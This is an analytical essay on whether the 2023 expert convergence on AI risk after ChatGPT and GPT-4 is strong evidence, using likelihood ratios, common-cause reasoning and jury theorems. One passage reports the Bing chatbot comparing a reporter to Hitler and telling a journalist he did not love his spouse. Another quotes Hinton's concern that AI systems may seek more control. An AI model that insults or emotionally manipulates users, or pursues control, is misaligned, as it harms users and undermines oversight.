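# ChatGPT and GPT-4 as a common cause of the 2023 convergence on AI risk

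## What experts came to agree on in 2023

In 2023 a number of well-known people who had mostly worked separately began making similar public statements about artificial intelligence. They said that AI as capable as a human might be near, that it could be catastrophic, and that governments should act. Some had helped invent the technology, and others had been warning about it for twenty years. These statements make up the 2023 convergence.

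The 2023 convergence on AI risk followed two releases by the AI company OpenAI. It released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a stronger model, on 14 March 2023. The releases came fifteen weeks apart and put the same kind of system in front of the public, so it makes sense to treat them as a single observation. Many of the people who converged were reacting to these releases, which makes their agreement hard to weigh. Agreement among ten people is much stronger evidence if each reached the conclusion separately than if they all watched the same demonstration.

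### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text and can then answer questions, write essays or correct computer code. OpenAI (2022) launched it as a free "research preview" and warned that it sometimes wrote plausible-sounding nonsense. The company had made it by taking a model that already existed in early 2022 and training it further using people's ratings of its answers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a million people signed up within five days. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

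Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, presented a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot on 7 February 2023. Testers soon published strange conversations with it. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023) describes two of them. The chatbot compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, and it told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him and that he did not really love his spouse. Microsoft limited the length of conversations and played down the episodes as a handful among about a million testers. As GeekWire reported, the company did not confirm until 14 March that the new Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks. Many people had therefore seen GPT-4 behave in disturbing ways before OpenAI announced it.

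OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4 focused on test scores, and Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, highlighted the results on standardized exams. The most striking result was on a simulated bar exam, where OpenAI said GPT-4 scored in around the top 10% of test takers and the previous model in around the bottom 10%. The company also conceded that GPT-4 still invented facts and made reasoning errors.

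*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, is dated 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By the time the letter reached the news on 29 March, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count had passed 27,000 by early May, but it should be treated with some caution because the Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted that pranksters had added false names to an early version of the list and that not every signatory agreed with the whole text.

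The release of GPT-4 clearly influenced the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The letter called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and it cited two papers, both about GPT-4, to support its claim that current systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks".

On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, then 75, announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Systems like ChatGPT build partly on his research on neural networks (programs loosely modelled on the connections between brain cells). Two days later he told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that until very recently he had thought the "existential crisis" was a long way off, according to Courthouse News' *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*.

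On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement for people to sign. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton among the signatories, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, then the leading AI companies. According to the release, nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so its list is shorter and more dependable than the pause letter's.

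The last major event of the year was a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed a joint declaration with the European Union. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test new systems. UK Parliament later heard that the summit had produced a plan for a shared scientific report on AI risk, led by Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the one-sentence statement.

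### Three traditions

Bengio and Hinton belong to the first of the groups that seemed to meet in 2023, the deep learning researchers. Deep learning, the method behind every system discussed here, trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. The two men shared the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun of Meta. For most of their careers they worked on getting neural networks to function at all and left catastrophic risk to others. Bengio had voiced concerns for years, but about things like job losses, automated weapons and biased data. By May 2023 he was describing himself as "pretty much aligned" with Hinton. LeCun did not join them. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reports that he disagreed "completely" that machines would dominate humans.

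The rationalist and AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, writers and donors, focused on catastrophe. Its members had argued since the early 2000s that a machine more intelligent than people might be impossible to control. Its best-known early figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has worked on the problem since 2001. Nate Soares, the institute's executive director, signed the pause letter. Yudkowsky refrained from signing because, he wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. People in this community held their view before ChatGPT, and in 2023 more people outside it came to share their concern.

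The third tradition consists of national security officials, particularly those in Washington who see advanced computer chips as a source of military power. They use export controls, which are rules about what companies may sell abroad. The US Commerce Department issued sweeping controls on sales of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT's release cannot have prompted them.

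Of the three groups, the security tradition has the weakest claim to a place in the convergence. The signatories of the one-sentence statement who come closest to it are people like Christine Parthemore, who directs a centre on strategic weapons, and Angela Kane, a former United Nations disarmament chief, neither of whom is a chip-control official. The security tradition overlaps with the other groups in its choice of tools, but that does not amount to a shared belief about extinction. The pause letter's signatories wanted governments to track "large pools of computational capability", which in practice means large numbers of advanced chips, and a government that already polices the sale of those chips is better placed to do this.

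### Three claims

What did all these people agree on? It helps to separate three claims that the newspapers of 2023 tended to run together.

The speed claim is that human-level AI (AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work) will arrive within about twenty years of 2023. The danger claim is that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The policy claim is that governments should act on AI. A person can accept any combination of these claims. AI might be harmless even if it arrives soon, or lethal even if it takes a century, and someone who dismisses both the speed and danger claims can still want regulation because of fraud or discrimination.

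| Statement | Speed claim | Danger claim | Policy claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March | No date | Only as questions | Yes, in detail |
| Hinton's interviews, May | Yes, though without a new date | Yes | Some, with doubts that anything would work |
| Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, May | No mention | Yes, as a risk | Yes, in outline |
| UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), November | No date | "Catastrophic" harm, no mention of extinction | Yes |

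Of these four, only Hinton took a position on timing. He had thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes him as no longer thinking so. That quote doesn't give his new forecast, but in another interview, used in Hamilton's *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (2023), he said that current systems were "very close" to human intelligence, which can't reasonably be read as a forecast of more than twenty years. The famous joint statements don't contain the speed claim, so evidence that experts converged on it would have to come from interviews and surveys.

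Hinton was again the most explicit about the danger. He expected that an AI able to set its own intermediate goals would soon notice that more control helps with almost any goal, and "if these things get carried away with getting more control, we're in trouble", as MIT Sloan quotes him. The pause letter asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" A person could answer no while thinking the risk tiny. The May statement is firmer, saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. But it gives no probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% could both sign it honestly. A signature is therefore evidence that a person takes the danger seriously, but very poor evidence of how likely they think it is. The governments at Bletchley went only as far as "serious,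 even catastrophic, harm", which could describe a cyberattack on a power grid.

Agreement was broadest on the policy claim, but that agreement is the least informative about the other two claims. The pause letter's signatories asked for a government moratorium if the laboratories would not stop voluntarily, along with new regulators, audits and legal liability for harm. The Bletchley governments promised safety testing and joint research. But people supported such proposals for different reasons. Bengio told the Associated Press in early May that his main concern was the use of chatbots to destabilise democracies and spread disinformation, which requires neither human-level AI nor any prospect of extinction. In the same Courthouse News report, Aidan Gomez, a co-inventor of the design behind ChatGPT, complained that talk of extinction was harming "real pragmatic policy efforts". He supported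 the policy work but opposed the danger claim, yet a tally of everyone who wanted governments to act in 2023 would count him as part of the consensus.

### Twenty opinions about one demonstration

Suppose we have sorted the statements properly and found twenty experts who assert the same claim, all of whom began asserting it after trying ChatGPT and GPT-4. Their agreement could count as twenty pieces of evidence, as one, or as something in between. We need two tools from probability theory to work out which.

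The first is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a parent thinks there's a 25% chance that their child has a fever. Their thermometer shows a high temperature 80% of the time when the child has a fever, and 20% of the time when the child doesn't. A high reading therefore has a likelihood ratio of 80 / 20 = 4.

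To use the ratio, turn the belief into odds. A belief of 25% means one chance for and three against, or odds of 1 to 3. The rule for updating is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

so the high reading takes the odds from 1 to 3 up to 4 to 3. Converting back, 4 chances out of 7 is 57%. The parent should now think a fever slightly more likely than not. A ratio of 1 would have left the belief where it was, and a ratio below 1 would have lowered it.

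When several observations each have their own ratio, the result depends almost entirely on whether it is legitimate to multiply the ratios together. Multiplying two high readings would give 4 × 4 = 16, odds of 16 to 3, and a belief of 84%. Twenty high readings would give a silly result, a ratio of about a trillion. Even twenty weak observations, each with a ratio of only 1.5, would raise belief in the parent from 25% to 99.9%. If those twenty amounted to a single observation with that ratio, it would rise only to 33%.

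Multiplying the ratios is legitimate under conditional independence, the second tool. Two opinions are independent given a fact if, once you know the fact, learning one opinion doesn't help you guess the other. Suppose the mother and father each use their own thermometer, and the two thermometers go wrong for unrelated reasons. Once you know whether the child has a fever, the mother's reading doesn't help you guess the father's. The readings are then independent given the truth about the fever, so you can multiply the ratios, and 84% is right.

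If both parents read the same thermometer, the father's report of a high temperature adds nothing to the mother's, provided that both can read the display. Even if we knew the child was healthy, hearing "high" from the mother would lead us to expect "high" from the father, because the same faulty thermometer would have misled them both. Their reports are independent given the number on the display, but not given whether the child has a fever, which is what we want to know. The combined ratio is therefore 4, and our belief that the child has a fever stays at 57%, however many relatives read the thermometer.

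GPT-4 is hard to interpret as evidence about AI risk. Hinton and LeCun both knew what such systems could do and came to opposite conclusions, so at least one of them misjudged what he saw. A second expert's opinion therefore has some value, because it can catch the first expert's misreading of the evidence. But if GPT-4 itself is misleading evidence, a second expert who relies on it can't catch that error.

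## Common observation, shared ideas and shared funding as causes of agreement

Besides ChatGPT and GPT-4, the experts of 2023 had other influences in common. Many knew the same arguments about AI risk, some may have depended on the same donors, and all could read what the others were saying. Any of these can make people agree, but how strongly their agreement supports the shared view depends heavily on what caused it.

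### Reichenbach's principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach linked agreement to causes in a book published in 1956, after his death. His common cause principle holds that if two things happen together more often than you would expect from their separate frequencies, either one causes the other or some earlier third thing causes both. If a third thing causes both, the two are independent given whether it happened, which Reichenbach called "screening off".

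Reichenbach's own example was a theatre troupe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) adds numbers to it. The leading man and the leading lady usually eat at the same restaurants. The food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor then has an 80% chance of falling ill, compared with 10% on other nights. Each is therefore ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unconnected, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. On nights with bad food, both are ill 64% of the time, which is what two unconnected illnesses would give (80% of 80%), so the food accounts for the whole connection.

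The principle applies to patterns and is weaker for single occasions. When both actors are ill, there is an 88% chance that the food was bad, so about one time in eight it was not. Likewise, two experts who began to warn about AI in the spring of 2023 may have had different reasons. Holding one common cause fixed also isn't enough when there are two. Experts who saw GPT-4 and had also read the same book about AI risk will agree more often than GPT-4 alone can explain.

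### Where the arrows run

A causal graph is a drawing in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. For a common observation, the arrows are

truth → event → opinions

In common observation, experts form their opinions after seeing the same event, and that event would probably have been different if the truth had been different. Otherwise, they could learn nothing about the question from it. An eclipse, for example, would look the same whether or not human-level AI was near.

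The speed claim is about the twenty years after 2023, and the arrival of human-level AI in 2040 can't have caused a product launch in 2022. So in the arrow from the truth to the event, "truth" has to mean the facts already in place that decide whether the claim will turn out right, such as how hard it is to get from large language models to human-level AI. If that step is fairly easy, a system as good as GPT-4 was more likely to appear by 2023.

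With shared ideas, the graph starts from an argument or its author:

argument → opinions

Several people may come to agree that advanced AI would be hard to control because they read the same argument for it. The writer might have made the same argument even if AI were easy to control.

Shared funding covers two mechanisms that people often lump together. Money can change what people say. A researcher who depends on a worried donor may play up their own worry or keep quiet about their doubts:

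funder → statements

Money can also leave everyone's opinion alone and decide whose opinion the public hears. The donor hires people who are already worried and pays for their reports, while researchers who aren't worried go and work on something else. In this case the opinion is a cause and not an effect:

opinion → being heard ← funder's preferences

There is also direct influence, where one expert's opinion is itself a cause of another's:

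first opinion → second opinion

If fifty researchers each think "if Hinton is worried, I should be too", his opinion is a common cause of theirs. The agreement between Hinton and any one of them isn't due to a common cause, because his opinion produced that researcher's.

### Four kinds of independence

Whether opinions are independent depends on what we hold fixed, and Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguished four possibilities.

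Unconditional independence requires that, with nothing held fixed, one opinion gives no information about another. This nearly always fails, and we should hope it does. If jurors are any good, one juror's vote of "guilty" is evidence that the defendant is guilty, so the next juror is more likely to vote the same way.

State-conditional independence is independence once the truth is held fixed. We need this kind to multiply likelihood ratios, and it is also the usual basis for Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. The theorem says that if each juror is more likely than not to be right and the jurors are independent in this sense, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. State-conditional independence fails when the jurors' votes have a common cause besides the truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of weather during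 a trial, where sunshine makes jurors see the good in the defendant. Even if we know that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote for innocence is evidence of sunshine, and therefore evidence that another juror will vote the same way.

Common-cause-conditional independence means that opinions are independent of one another given all their common causes, including the weather. This is Reichenbach's principle applied to opinions. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that this independence holds whenever no opinion causes another, provided that the causal graph is correct.

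Problem-conditional independence holds fixed both the common causes and the truth. The truth is usually one of the common causes, but not always. Suppose jurors learn that the defendant in a poisoning case had bought cyanide. The purchase influences the jurors and made the murder easier, but the murder did not affect what the jurors know. AI may be a similar case. If ChatGPT's success drew money into the field and so brought human-level AI forward, it partly caused what people take it to be a sign of. To ask whether a majority is right, we therefore have to hold the truth fixed too.

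Problem-conditional independence can fail when opinions change the truth, as when a prediction of a bank run causes one. Warnings about AI could have the opposite effect, since the claim that AI is dangerous may turn out false if experts believe it and governments heed their warnings. We can mostly avoid this problem by asking how dangerous AI was on the course it was following in 2023.

This table shows which kinds of independence remain when each source of agreement acts alone. For funding that selects who gets heard, the table covers only the people selected.

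| Source of agreement | Nothing fixed | Truth fixed | Common causes fixed | Common causes and truth fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: each expert ran a separate test | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Common observation | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Shared ideas | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Funding that changes statements | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Funding that selects who is heard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
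| Direct influence | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A test of independence can't distinguish between common observation, shared ideas and funding that changes what people say, so we also have to ask whether the common cause is evidential, meaning related to the truth. Fingerprints and room temperature can both sway a jury, but only fingerprints are evidential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) similarly sorts the common causes of votes into shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and irrelevant influences such as noise or heat. Funding is usually closest to the irrelevant influences, but it pushes people in a particular direction, while heat just makes them judge badly.

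A spy story from Dietrich and Spiekermann helps explain why independence fails so thoroughly when funders select who is heard. An intelligence agency has one agent watching each of two suspects, who will meet if and only if both leave home at noon. Each agent's opinion depends only on his own suspect, so the two opinions are independent. Suppose we learn that no meeting took place, and that the first agent expected one. The first suspect must have left home, so the second must have stayed in, and the second agent presumably expected no meeting. The opinions are now connected because we have fixed a common effect of the suspects' movements.

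The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that causal modelling calls a common effect like this a collider. Being heard is a collider too, because it depends on both the expert's opinion and the funder's preferences. If the first expert we hear is alarmed, we learn something about which opinions the funder prefers, and so about what the next expert will say. This happens even though the experts didn't influence each other and the funder didn't cause their opinions, so holding the causes of their opinions fixed doesn't remove the correlation between the opinions we hear.

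### What the agreement is worth

To find out what a second expert adds, take the first expert's warning as given and compare two probabilities:

added likelihood ratio = chance of a second warning if the claim is true ÷ chance of a second warning if the claim is false

The extreme case is copying. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at three classmates' answers. Beth and Chad agree, and Anna disagrees. Two against one would favour Beth and Chad's answer, unless Chad copied from Beth. In that case he would have written her answer whether it was right or wrong, so his answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence beyond hers.

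Barnett is responding to the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who objects that people are often less passive than this. If Chad checked Beth's answer before copying it, or just made sure that she was good at logic, his agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. Barnett largely grants this. His own test is whether we could have predicted the second opinion from the first. If we could have predicted it with certainty, the two opinions together are only as much evidence as one. So a researcher who signed a statement because Hinton had signed it adds little evidence, while one who checked Hinton's reasons for mistakes, and would have said so on finding one, adds more.

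Even moderate deference can make a large group unreliable. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model in which each voter either follows an opinion leader or votes on their own judgement. A very large group is reliable only if the chance of following is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is each voter's chance of being right alone. Above that limit, the group is wrong whenever its leader is. For voters who are right 60% of the time on their own, the limit is one in six.

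A common observation is better evidence than this because it carries information about the world. It can still mislead everyone at once, like the parents' shared thermometer. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera. A juror will rarely get this case right, except perhaps by not paying attention. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) treats the shared evidence, rather than the truth, as the latest common cause of the votes, which limits how much we can learn from any number of votes.

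Funding that changes what researchers say makes their statements weaker evidence. Suppose that a researcher left alone would warn about AI with a probability of 60% if the danger claim is true and 30% if it is false, which gives a warning a likelihood ratio of 2. If a donor then offers money for warnings, and half of the researchers always warn as a result while the others are unaffected, the overall probabilities rise to 80% and 65%, and the ratio drops to 1.23. If all of them always warn, the ratio is 1, and any number of warnings is no evidence for the claim.

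Selection can do the same damage even when every researcher's opinion is honest. In a field of 1,000 such researchers, about 600 would be worried if the danger claim were true and about 300 if it were false. A donor with fifty jobs for worried researchers could fill them in either case, so the agreement among those fifty has a likelihood ratio of 1. The useful number is the share of the whole field that is worried, and to learn it we would also have to ask the researchers the donor passed over.

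The exception is a donor who looked into AI risk and would have funded something else had the danger seemed small. That donor's funding is some evidence of the danger, but it depends on one person's judgement. If a thousand grantees simply repeat what the donor thinks, their agreement is no more evidence than the donor's opinion alone.

Arguments fall in between, because a reader can check them. Suppose a careful reader accepts a sound argument 90% of the time and a flawed one 70% of the time, because flaws are hard to spot. One reader's acceptance then favours the argument being sound by 90 to 70, a ratio of about 1.3. If ten readers check it separately and all accept it, the ratio rises to about 12. So if many people have tried to refute an argument and failed, that is evidence that it is sound.

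Rejections are also evidence, and on these numbers they are stronger evidence than acceptances. The reader rejects a sound argument 10% of the time and a flawed one 30% of the time, so one rejection has a likelihood ratio of 1/3 and cancels more than four acceptances. This makes it hard to weigh the 2023 convergence by its signatories, because people who read the arguments about AI risk and weren't persuaded had nothing to sign.

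By reasoning alone, a reader can check whether a conclusion follows, but not whether a premise about the behaviour of future AI systems is true. Readers who all think in the same way will also miss the same flaws. In an example from Barnett, Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, and millions of other people tell it from the way chickens strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says that a passing chicken is female and the millions say it's male, an onlooker should be about 50% confident either way, because only two methods are involved and they are equally good. A community that judges AI by a single style of reasoning is in a similar position to the millions, though its members' agreement should count for somewhat more than one opinion because people do misapply arguments.

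### Three hard cases

Someone might have read the arguments about AI risk in 2015, found them interesting, done nothing, and then become alarmed on trying ChatGPT. Both a shared idea and a common observation contributed to that alarm, and some arithmetic can separate them. Suppose that since 2015 this person has thought that if human-level AI arrived within twenty years, there would be a 30% chance of catastrophe. Before ChatGPT they gave such an early arrival a 10% chance, so the chance of a catastrophe by that route was 3%. After ChatGPT they give it a 50% chance, which raises the chance of catastrophe fivefold, to 15%, although they have learned nothing new about how dangerous AI would be.

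The event caused all of that change, but the 30% came from the argument. Twenty people with this history are therefore weaker evidence for the danger claim than their sudden alarm suggests, because they all reacted to the same event and had all got their view of the danger from the same reading. Bengio may be such a case, depending on what he had read and when.

It's harder to classify people who never used the system and only read alarming articles about it. It helps to ask whether the articles would have been different if the system had been different. Microsoft had about a million people testing its Bing chatbot, and newspapers reported a declaration of love and a comparison to Hitler rather than the chatbot's ordinary answers. A chatbot that misbehaved constantly and one that misbehaved once in a hundred thousand conversations could have produced much the same headlines. The headlines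 showed that the system could behave strangely, but gave almost no information about how often.

Reports of GPT-4's bar exam result were closer to observation, because the articles would have been different if GPT-4 had done as badly as the previous model. Readers still had to trust OpenAI's report of the score. And if the journalist's alarm moved them rather than the facts in the article, that was direct influence.

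Lastly, a donor might have tried GPT-4, taken fright and started paying for research on AI risk. The graph is then

truth → event → funder → opinions

Funding that a donor gave in response to ChatGPT's release does depend on the truth about AI risk, but only through what the release showed the donor. Someone who has already taken the release into account learns only how the donor interpreted it. That interpretation is worth one more opinion at best, and probably less if the donor knows less about AI than the experts do. Dates can help to identify such funding. Money that a donor committed before the release on 30 November 2022 can't have been a reaction to it, so if that money made experts agree, their agreement wasn't a response to ChatGPT.

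## The most that many readings of one event can show

Some experts became worried about AI because of what they saw ChatGPT and GPT-4 do, rather than because of an argument, a donor or a colleague. Their agreement is better evidence than agreement that came from those other sources, but there is a limit to how much it can show, and adding more experts doesn't raise the limit.

### The argument for discounting

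The case for discounting this agreement has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The experts changed their view because of the event.
2. It was the same event for all of them.
3. Given the event, their opinions do not depend any further on whether the claim is true.
4. So their agreement supports the claim no more strongly than the event would if someone interpreted it perfectly.

Premise 1 restricts the argument to changes of view. If an expert gave the speed claim a 20% chance before ChatGPT and a 60% chance afterwards, the argument applies only to the rise. Yudkowsky was worried two decades before GPT-4 existed, so the argument doesn't apply to his basic view.

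Premise 2 allows experts to differ in how much of the shared evidence they used. One may have spent weeks testing ChatGPT while another only read about GPT-4's bar exam score. The philosophers Dietrich and List, whose model of juries makes this argument precise, allow for jurors who miss part of the evidence, such as a smile on the defendant's face. They require only that whatever each juror used came from the same body of evidence. An expert who changed their mind because of an unrelated experiment would therefore violate the premise.

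The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Dietrich and List call "Common Signal". It implies that if GPT-4 had come out with the same answers and exam scores, but human-level AI were a century away, the experts would have been just as likely to react as they did. This is because they could learn about the coming century only through the event. That assumption is reasonable for people who learned everything they knew about GPT-4 from its public release, but it fails for anyone with private evidence, such as unpublished results from their own laboratory.

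The conclusion then follows by averaging. The event could have turned out in many ways. GPT-4 might have failed the bar exam, for instance, or ChatGPT might have been too unreliable to attract many users. For each possible outcome there is some chance that the experts would have ended up agreeing as they did, and by premise 3 that chance is the same whether the claim is true or false. The truth of the claim affects only how probable each outcome was. So the likelihood ratio of the agreement is a weighted average of the outcomes' own ratios, and an average can't be larger than the largest number in it. That largest number is the ceiling, the highest likelihood ratio that any number of readings of one event can supply. (A reading is an expert's interpretation of what the event shows.)

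The ceiling is the same whether the experts think separately, talk to each other or copy each other, as long as nobody brings in information from outside the event. In an early draft of their model, Dietrich and List even suggested counting the jury's whole deliberation as part of the body of evidence. But a group whose members copy each other needs more members to get as close to the ceiling.

### Condorcet's jury and a stray hair

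The argument conflicts with the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. According to the theorem, if jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the jurors to repeated tosses of one coin biased towards the truth. If each juror is right 65% of the time, the share of correct votes in a large jury will settle near 65%, well over half. Eleven such jurors reach the right verdict about 85% of the time, and 101 of them about 99.9% of the time.

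Dietrich and List found this too good to be true. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of the crime, and every juror concludes that the person must have been there. Adding jurors doesn't help, because they see the same hair. Condorcet's result would apply if each new juror brought new, independent evidence, but courts give all jurors the same evidence and forbid them to use any other. Dietrich and List think many expert panels are in the same position.

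Their model therefore puts the body of evidence between the truth and the votes. They suppose that any body of evidence has an ideal reading, the one the best possible interpreter would give without knowing the truth. If the ideal reading is wrong, the evidence is misleading, as the hair would be if the innocent person had no alibi. Condorcet defined competence as a juror's chance of being right, but Dietrich and List define it as a juror's chance of matching the ideal reading. They assume only that this chance is above one half, and they let it vary with the evidence. It might be 95% when the evidence is overwhelming and 55% when it is confusing.

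They prove that as the jury grows, the chance that its majority matches the ideal reading approaches 100%, but the chance that its majority is right approaches only the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. Suppose the evidence points the right way 80% of the time and each juror matches the ideal reading 75% of the time. Each juror is then right 65% of the time, the same as the Condorcet jurors above, either by reading good evidence well (80% of 75%, or 60%) or by misreading bad evidence (20% of 25%, or 5%). But a jury of 11 reaches the right verdict about 78% of the time, compared with 85% for a Condorcet jury of that size. A jury of 101 does so about 80% of the time, compared with 99.9%, and no larger jury can exceed 80%.

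The proof works because jurors face two kinds of error and voting removes only one. Jurors misread the evidence in different ways. One juror takes the defendant's smile as a sign of innocence and another takes it as a sign of guilt, and in a large jury such errors mostly cancel out. An error in the evidence itself affects every juror in the same direction, so voting doesn't cancel it.

We can see this by adding jurors one at a time. Suppose we know that the defendant is innocent, and the first ten jurors have all voted "guilty". Dietrich and List point out that we should now expect the eleventh to vote "guilty" as well, because ten wrong votes are a strong sign of misleading evidence. On the numbers above, the ten votes raise the chance of an eleventh "guilty" vote from 35% to 75%. If the defendant were guilty, the chance after the same ten votes would also be 75%, so the eleventh vote is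 no evidence about guilt.

Influence between jurors is less of an obstacle than shared evidence, which can keep a jury short of certainty however large it gets. In most models of influence, a growing jury still approaches certainty if the influence is weak enough, but it needs more jurors to get equally close.

Experts clearly differ in how well they interpret a system like GPT-4, but the limit still holds as long as their average chance of matching the ideal reading is above one half. It also holds if ChatGPT's success helped to bring human-level AI forward, provided that the truth is connected to the votes only through the evidence.

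### Ten experts and one event

To turn this into a likelihood ratio, suppose that each expert reads the event as either favouring a claim ("yes") or not ("no"). Let a be the probability that the ideal reading is right, and assume for simplicity that a is the same whether the claim is true or false. Let p be the probability that an expert's reading matches the ideal one.

If the ideal reading is yes, each expert says yes with probability p and no with probability 1 − p. If the ideal reading is no, these probabilities swap. Each yes therefore favours an ideal reading of yes by a ratio of r = p/(1 − p), and each no cancels one yes. Only the surplus d of yes readings over no readings matters, and together the readings favour an ideal reading of yes by a ratio of rᵈ.

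That tells us about the event, and we want to know about the claim. If the claim is true, the ideal reading is yes with probability a and no with probability 1 − a. If the claim is false, it's the other way round. Putting the two steps together gives

likelihood ratio = [a × rᵈ + (1 − a)] ÷ [(1 − a) × rᵈ + a]

which is a simplified form of Dietrich and List's own result.

This example again uses a = 0.8 and p = 0.75, so r = 3. These values are not estimates for ChatGPT. One expert who says yes gives a ratio of (0.8 × 3 + 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 3 + 0.8), which is 2.6 ÷ 1.4, or 1.86. The table shows what happens as the surplus grows, for someone who initially gave the claim a 25% chance. The last two columns show the results of mistakenly treating the experts as independent given the truth and multiplying 1.86 by itself.

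| Surplus of yes readings | Ratio, one shared event | Belief, from 25% | Ratio if treated as independent | Belief, from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 38% | 1.86 | 38% |
| 2 | 2.85 | 49% | 3.45 | 53% |
| 3 | 3.52 | 54% | 6.40 | 68% |
| 5 | 3.94 | 57% | 22 | 88% |
| 10 | 4.00 | 57% | 488 | 99% |

The two methods give the same result for the first expert and only slightly different results for the second. By the tenth, we are a little more confident than not under one method and almost certain under the other. In this example all ten experts can easily be wrong, because the event itself supports the wrong conclusion one time in five. Anyone who reasons that "ten leading scientists can't all be wrong" is using the last column.

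The experts are still worth consulting. The second one raises the ratio by about half, and for someone who can't judge GPT-4 for themselves, five agreeing experts can raise it to more than twice what one expert gives. By then, that person has learned nearly everything experts can tell them about this event, so another thousand will hardly change their mind.

As d grows, the ratio approaches a/(1 − a), which here is 0.8/0.2 = 4. This ceiling doesn't depend on p, so better experts reach it sooner but don't raise it. If every expert matched the ideal reading 90% of the time, a surplus of two would give a ratio of 3.8. At 60%, a surplus of ten would give about the same ratio, and we would need around fifty experts to expect a surplus that large.

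Dissent weakens the evidence only by reducing the surplus of yes readings over no readings. Fifteen yes readings and five no readings are worth exactly as much as ten yes readings and none. Twenty experts with p = 0.75 should split about fifteen to five, and all twenty would match the ideal reading only 0.3% of the time. If twenty real experts were unanimous, we should suspect that they read better than we had assumed or that they weren't thinking separately, but neither would lift the ratio above 4. The surplus has to account for everyone who looked at GPT-4 and wasn't moved by it.

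### What raises the ceiling

The ceiling, a/(1 − a), depends only on how often the event misleads, and a small change in a can change it considerably. At a = 0.6 the ceiling is 1.5, and no number of experts can raise a 25% belief above 33%. At a = 0.9 the ceiling is 9, and the same belief can rise to 75%.

Dietrich and List put this in terms of reasonable doubt. If a court convicts only when guilt is more than 95% probable, and even the ideal reading of the evidence doesn't get that far, then a unanimous jury of ten million shouldn't convict either. Starting from 25%, we would need a likelihood ratio of 57 to reach 95%, which means an event that misleads no more than once in 58 times. The experts' agreement shows only what they think ChatGPT showed, so we need other evidence of how often events like it mislead to judge whether it meets that standard.

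Real events may also be more misleading in one direction than the other. The general form of the ceiling is

chance of an ideal yes if the claim is true ÷ chance of an ideal yes if the claim is false

Suppose impressive chatbots were likely to appear by 2023 in any case, so that the ideal reading had a 90% chance of being yes if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false. The ceiling is then only 1.5, because a yes is likely either way. If they had not appeared, that would have been more informative, with a ratio of 10 to 40, or one quarter, which would have cut a 25% belief to about 8%. Each claim also needs its own pair of probabilities. The same chatbot could be good evidence for the speed claim and poor evidence for the danger claim, so the experts' agreement would have a different ceiling for each.

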